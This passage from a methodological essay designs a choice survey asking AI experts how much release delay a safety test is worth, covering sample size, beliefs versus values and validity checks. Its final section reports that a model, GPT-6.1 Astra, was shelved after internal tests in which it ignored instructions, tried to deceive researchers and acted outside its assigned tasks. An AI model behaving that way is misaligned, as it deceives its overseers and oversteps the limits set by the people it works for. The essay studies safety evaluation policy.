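| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the decision | 4 months | 12 months |
| Dangerous systems the test catches | 50 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| Safe systems it wrongly flags | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Rival developers | carry on | also wait |

The expert can choose Plan A, Plan B, immediate release without a test, or no release at all. Johnston and colleagues warn that with more than two options, people have an incentive to answer truthfully only under narrower conditions. The risk of untruthful answers seems worth taking here, because with only two options a supporter of a ban would have to misreport their view.

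Researchers can limit the damage by also analysing each expert's first choice separately, since no earlier question could have influenced it. They must also be honest about who will use the results. Falsely telling experts that a regulator has asked for their answers would make the survey feel more consequential, but Johnston and colleagues say this kind of deception can undermine a study.

### How many experts

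A common rule of thumb for the sample size comes from Bryan Orme, who explains the subject in a textbook chapter (Orme (2019), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*). The number of people should be at least

$$n = \frac{500\,c}{t\,a} = \frac{500 \times 4}{10 \times 2} = 100$$

where *c* is the largest number of levels of any attribute, *t* the number of tasks per person and *a* the number of options per task, leaving out fixed ones such as immediate release. A hundred experts would see 2,000 plans between them, so each of the four delays would appear about 500 times.

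A hundred people is probably far too few. The rule doesn't account for how strongly people react to each attribute, and this version ignores interactions. If a month of delay seems worse when rivals carry on, researchers need to estimate that too. The usual version for interactions replaces the four levels with the 16 combinations of two four-level attributes, which raises the sample to 400. *Sample size for a discrete choice experiment*, a page by the survey company SurveyEngine, suggests 150 to 300 people for most academic studies. It defines *c* as the number of weights to estimate, however, so the same formula can give different sample sizes.

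Some specialists don't use the rule at all. In the forum thread *On sample size, choice tasks and alternatives*, Michiel Bliemer wrote that no sample-size formula exists for these models unless the researcher already has estimates of the weights. A pilot study would provide those estimates. 100 AI experts would make about half as many choices as the cancer survey collected from people who had had cancer, and the survey's estimate for that group was still imprecise.

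At the 15 percent response rate that AI Impacts achieved, getting 400 responses would take about 2,700 invitations. That is feasible for AI researchers in general, but perhaps not for people who have tested systems for dangerous abilities. Pretesting would reduce the pool further, because the 48 experts in six focus groups of eight would have seen the questions before the real survey.

### Same values, different answers

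Suppose an expert would release the system if there were no test. The test then helps by stopping a dangerous launch and does harm by stopping a safe one. Before counting the cost of delay, it is worth

$$p\,s\,L - (1-p)\,f\,B$$

where *p* is the expert's own estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous systems the test catches, *L* the loss from launching a dangerous system, *f* the share of safe systems it wrongly flags, and *B* the benefit of launching a safe one.

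Maya and Tom, two imaginary experts, have identical values. Both put *L* at 400, *B* at 100 and the harm from a year's delay at 10. The test catches half of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones. Maya thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system is dangerous, so for her the test is worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, or about 18 days of delay. Tom thinks the chance is 15 percent, so for him the test is worth 30 − 8.5 = 21.5, or a little over two years.

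If rivals' behaviour makes no difference to Maya or Tom, Maya would choose immediate release in the sample task and Tom would choose Plan B. A researcher could easily conclude that Tom cares more about safety.

As with higher stakes in the earlier example, a higher estimate of the risk lengthens the acceptable wait only up to a point. With these values, anyone who puts the risk above 20 percent would hold the system back if there were no test. For them the test helps by allowing a safe launch, and it is worth

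$$(1-p)(1-f)\,B - p\,(1-s)\,L$$

| Expert's estimate of the risk | Longest acceptable wait |
|---|---|
| 3% | none |
| 5% | 18 days |
| 10% | 1.1 years |
| 15% | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 25% | 1.8 years |
| 35% | none |

An expert at 3 percent and one at 35 percent would both refuse to wait, but the first would release the system and the second would not.

More choices of the same kind can't separate beliefs from values, because *p* and *L* appear in the formula only as the product *pL*, and *B* only as (1 − *p*)*B*. For Maya these products are 20 and 95. Suppose someone else thought the danger twice as likely and a disaster half as bad, and valued a safe launch at about 106. They would have the same two products, so they would answer every question the survey could ask about delays, detection and false alarms as Maya does.

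### Asking for the probability

The most direct remedy is to ask each expert for *p*. From the choices, researchers can estimate how much extra delay an expert would accept for a test that catches ten more dangerous systems in every 100. For Maya it is 2.4 months and for Tom 7.2 months. Scaled up to a test that catches every dangerous system instead of none, that is two years for Maya and six for Tom. Dividing by each person's probability gives

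$$\frac{2}{0.05} = \frac{6}{0.15} = 40 \text{ years}$$

Both therefore think a disaster would be as bad as 40 years of delay. A regulator could combine this number with someone else's estimate of the danger.

The division magnifies errors in small probabilities. If Maya chose as though the risk were 5 percent but wrote down 1 percent, researchers would conclude that she considers a disaster as bad as 200 years of delay. Such a mistake is quite possible, since estimates of extinction risk have differed enormously depending on whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X".

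Johnston and colleagues describe another difficulty, which economists call endogeneity. Other factors that influence an expert's choices may also influence their answer to the supporting question. Someone who has just voted for ten long delays may also report a high risk to justify them. Asking about the risk first avoids this, but may make danger more prominent in the later choices. Researchers could ask a random half of the experts about the risk before the choices and the rest afterwards, to see whether the order matters.

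### Fixing the probability, and whether people accept it

Researchers could instead tell everyone to assume a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous. If experts accept the figure, any remaining differences in their answers come from their values. But if Maya and Tom still use their own estimates, the researchers will divide two years and six years by 10 percent and conclude that a disaster is as bad as 20 years of delay for Maya and 60 for Tom, even though the two have the same values.

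*Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) describes three ways people can respond to a stated fact they doubt. They can accept it for the purpose of the question, reject the whole scenario, or replace the fact with their own belief and then answer. The last response, called scenario adjustment, is the hardest to notice because the answer looks normal.

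Survey respondents may answer according to their own beliefs instead of the facts they are given. Researchers studied this in a survey of American adults about tests that would lower the risk of illnesses such as cancer and heart disease. Each question offered two programmes or neither, and stated the age at which the person would otherwise fall ill. A man whose relatives had heart attacks at 50 might read that his own would come at 70, but answer as though it would come at 50. After each choice, respondents said when they thought the benefits of each programme would start for them personally.

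| Respondent's answer | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the stated period | 4,133 | 27% |
| Earlier than stated | 8,209 | 55% |
| Later than stated | 1,542 | 10% |
| Never | 1,156 | 8% |

Correcting for these answers changed the values considerably. For a 45-year-old facing an illness that kills after a year, willingness to pay for a one-in-a-million cut in risk rose from $4.59 to $7.61 if the illness started immediately. If it started in 20 years, willingness to pay fell from $2.53 to below zero, which the authors treat as zero.

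The 27 percent may exaggerate how often people disbelieved the survey. The question asked when respondents would "begin to value highly" the lower risk, and someone could value it years before the illness was due. Cameron and colleagues admit that the wording was not ideal. The figures for an immediate illness are also extrapolations, because every illness in the survey started at least a year later. Even so, wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large mismatch.

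Lundhede, Jacobsen and colleagues found something similar in a choice experiment on nature conservation under climate change, reported in *Incorporating outcome uncertainty and prior outcome beliefs in stated preferences*. People disliked policies with uncertain results, and their prior beliefs explained a significant part of that dislike. The researchers warn that even when a survey states an "objective" level of uncertainty, people may still value something other than what was intended.

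Neither study sampled experts. AI researchers often reason from assumptions they don't share, which should help. But many have argued publicly about how dangerous AI is, and an expert who has spent years defending an estimate of 1 percent may find it hard to answer as though the risk were 10 percent.

### Varying the probability

The third remedy is to vary the stated risk, so that experts assume a 5 percent chance of danger in some tasks and 15 percent in others. Both plans in a task would have the same figure, so it could not favour one plan directly, but it should change how much the expert cares about detection. The weight on detection should triple if experts fully accept the stated figures and stay the same if they ignore them.

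Many experts will probably do something in between. Suppose an expert's working estimate is a mixture of their own belief *p* and the stated risk *r*:

$$q = (1-k)\,p + k\,r$$

Here *k* is 1 for someone who accepts the scenario completely and 0 for someone who disregards it. An expert who believes the risk is 10 percent and whose *k* is one half would use 7.5 percent when the survey sets it at 5 percent, and 12.5 percent when the survey sets it at 15. The weight on detection would then rise by two thirds instead of tripling. If researchers also have the expert's own estimate of *p*, they can work out *k* and correct for it.

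*Valuing publicly sponsored research projects* (Burghart, Cameron and Gerdes, 2007) describes a survey that varied risks in a similar way. It stated the risks that a project would fail outright and that private companies would make it redundant. The analysis allowed for respondents who adjusted these risks or ignored them. An AI safety test faces much the same risks, since it may reveal nothing, or a rival's launch may make the wait pointless.

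The analyst still has to assume how people use a stated risk. Glenk and Colombo made risk an attribute of a climate project and compared several models of how respondents process it in *Modelling outcome-related risk in choice experiments*. Wu, Mentzakis and Schaafsma (2022) also examined competing assumptions in *Exploring Different Assumptions about Outcome-Related Risk Perceptions in Discrete Choice Experiments*. For AI experts, the most important comparison is between a model that multiplies risk by detection, as the formula does, and one that adds them.

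The best design would probably ask experts for their own estimates, vary the stated risk, and ask after two or three tasks which figure they had in mind. Varying the risk adds another attribute to a survey that already needs many respondents, but without it researchers have to take the experts' word that they accepted the scenario.

Whether researchers should correct the answers for the experts' own beliefs depends on how the answers will be used. To predict how a panel of experts would vote, researchers should leave those beliefs in, because they would also affect the votes. If the regulator wants to combine the experts' values with probabilities from better forecasters, researchers need to make the correction.

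Experts may also hesitate because the scenario omits information they would have in a real case, such as the system's technical documentation. The economist Charles Manski recommended asking people for the probability that they would choose each option, rather than for a definite choice. Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa tried this with future doctors in *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*. An AI expert could similarly say there is a 70 percent chance that they would recommend Plan B if they had read the documentation.

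### How the survey could fail

Researchers should say in advance which results would count against the survey. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but publishing them beforehand would stop anyone from changing them later.

| Check | The survey fails if |
|---|---|
| Equal steps in detection | going from 70 to 90 in 100 adds less than half as much to a plan's score as going from 30 to 50 |
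| Higher stated risk | the weight on detection rises by less than half when the risk experts say they used triples |
| A useless test | more than 10 percent of experts choose to wait for it |
| A plainly better plan | more than 10 percent choose the worse one |
| A repeated task | fewer than 70 percent give the same answer |

The checks on detection and risk are scope tests, but unlike most scope tests they predict how large the response should be. In the formula, each extra dangerous system caught is worth *pL*, so equal increases in detection should count equally, and tripling the risk should triple the weight on detection. These predictions hold for any *L*, so an expert can't fail the checks just by having unusual values. But they assume that experts weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and someone who thinks any serious risk of disaster is unacceptable might reasonably answer differently.

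The useless test flags 20 in 100 dangerous systems and 20 in 100 safe ones, so a flag gives no information. Waiting for it amounts to cancelling one launch in five at random. Experts should prefer either immediate release or no release, depending on whether they want the system released. Anyone who chooses the test either hasn't understood it or wants the delay for its own sake.

In the task where one plan is plainly better, both plans should have the same delay and treat rivals alike, differing only in detection and false alarms. Otherwise a supporter of a ban might choose the worse plan because it takes longer, and researchers would mistake a firm opinion for carelessness. Follow-up questions should identify such people so that researchers can report their answers separately.

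Johnston and colleagues say that no single test should decide whether a study is valid. This makes sense for a repeated task, where a poor result may only mean that respondents were tired. But if the weight on detection hardly changes when the risk triples, researchers should not publish an exchange rate between delay and safety knowledge, even if the survey passes every other test.

### Comparing answers with a real decision

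On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

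This case is a weak benchmark for a survey on AI delay, although it looks like the real choice that such a survey needs for comparison. It shows what one company, OpenAI, did after seeing a bad test result, while the survey asks how long people would wait before knowing the result. At most, the case supports the assumption that a flag can stop a launch.

Users also lost fairly little. They already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same month, so they missed an upgrade, though Gangwar writes that people expected a major one. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation. With the payoffs used above, cancelling a launch worth 100 makes sense only if the risk is above 20 percent. If an upgrade is worth 10 and a dangerous one would still lose 400, cancelling makes sense at any risk above about 2.4 percent. The decision therefore reveals much less about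 how far OpenAI would go for safety than if users had had no similar model.

A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have cancelled it for commercial reasons alone. Also, a single decision cannot give an exchange rate between delay and safety knowledge.

A better benchmark would need a developer's help. Suppose a company let a panel of experts decide by majority vote whether each of its minor models should get two more weeks of outside testing before launch. Researchers could give a random half of the panel the binding vote and ask the other half the same question hypothetically. After a dozen launches with different tests, they could compare the weights from the two halves, much as Hainmueller and his colleagues compared survey answers with Swiss citizenship votes.

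Johnston and colleagues point out that a survey may be unnecessary where researchers can already observe real values, except to predict choices outside the observed range. A regulator would be in that position because the votes would cover only two-week delays, so it would have to rely on the survey for delays of a year or more.
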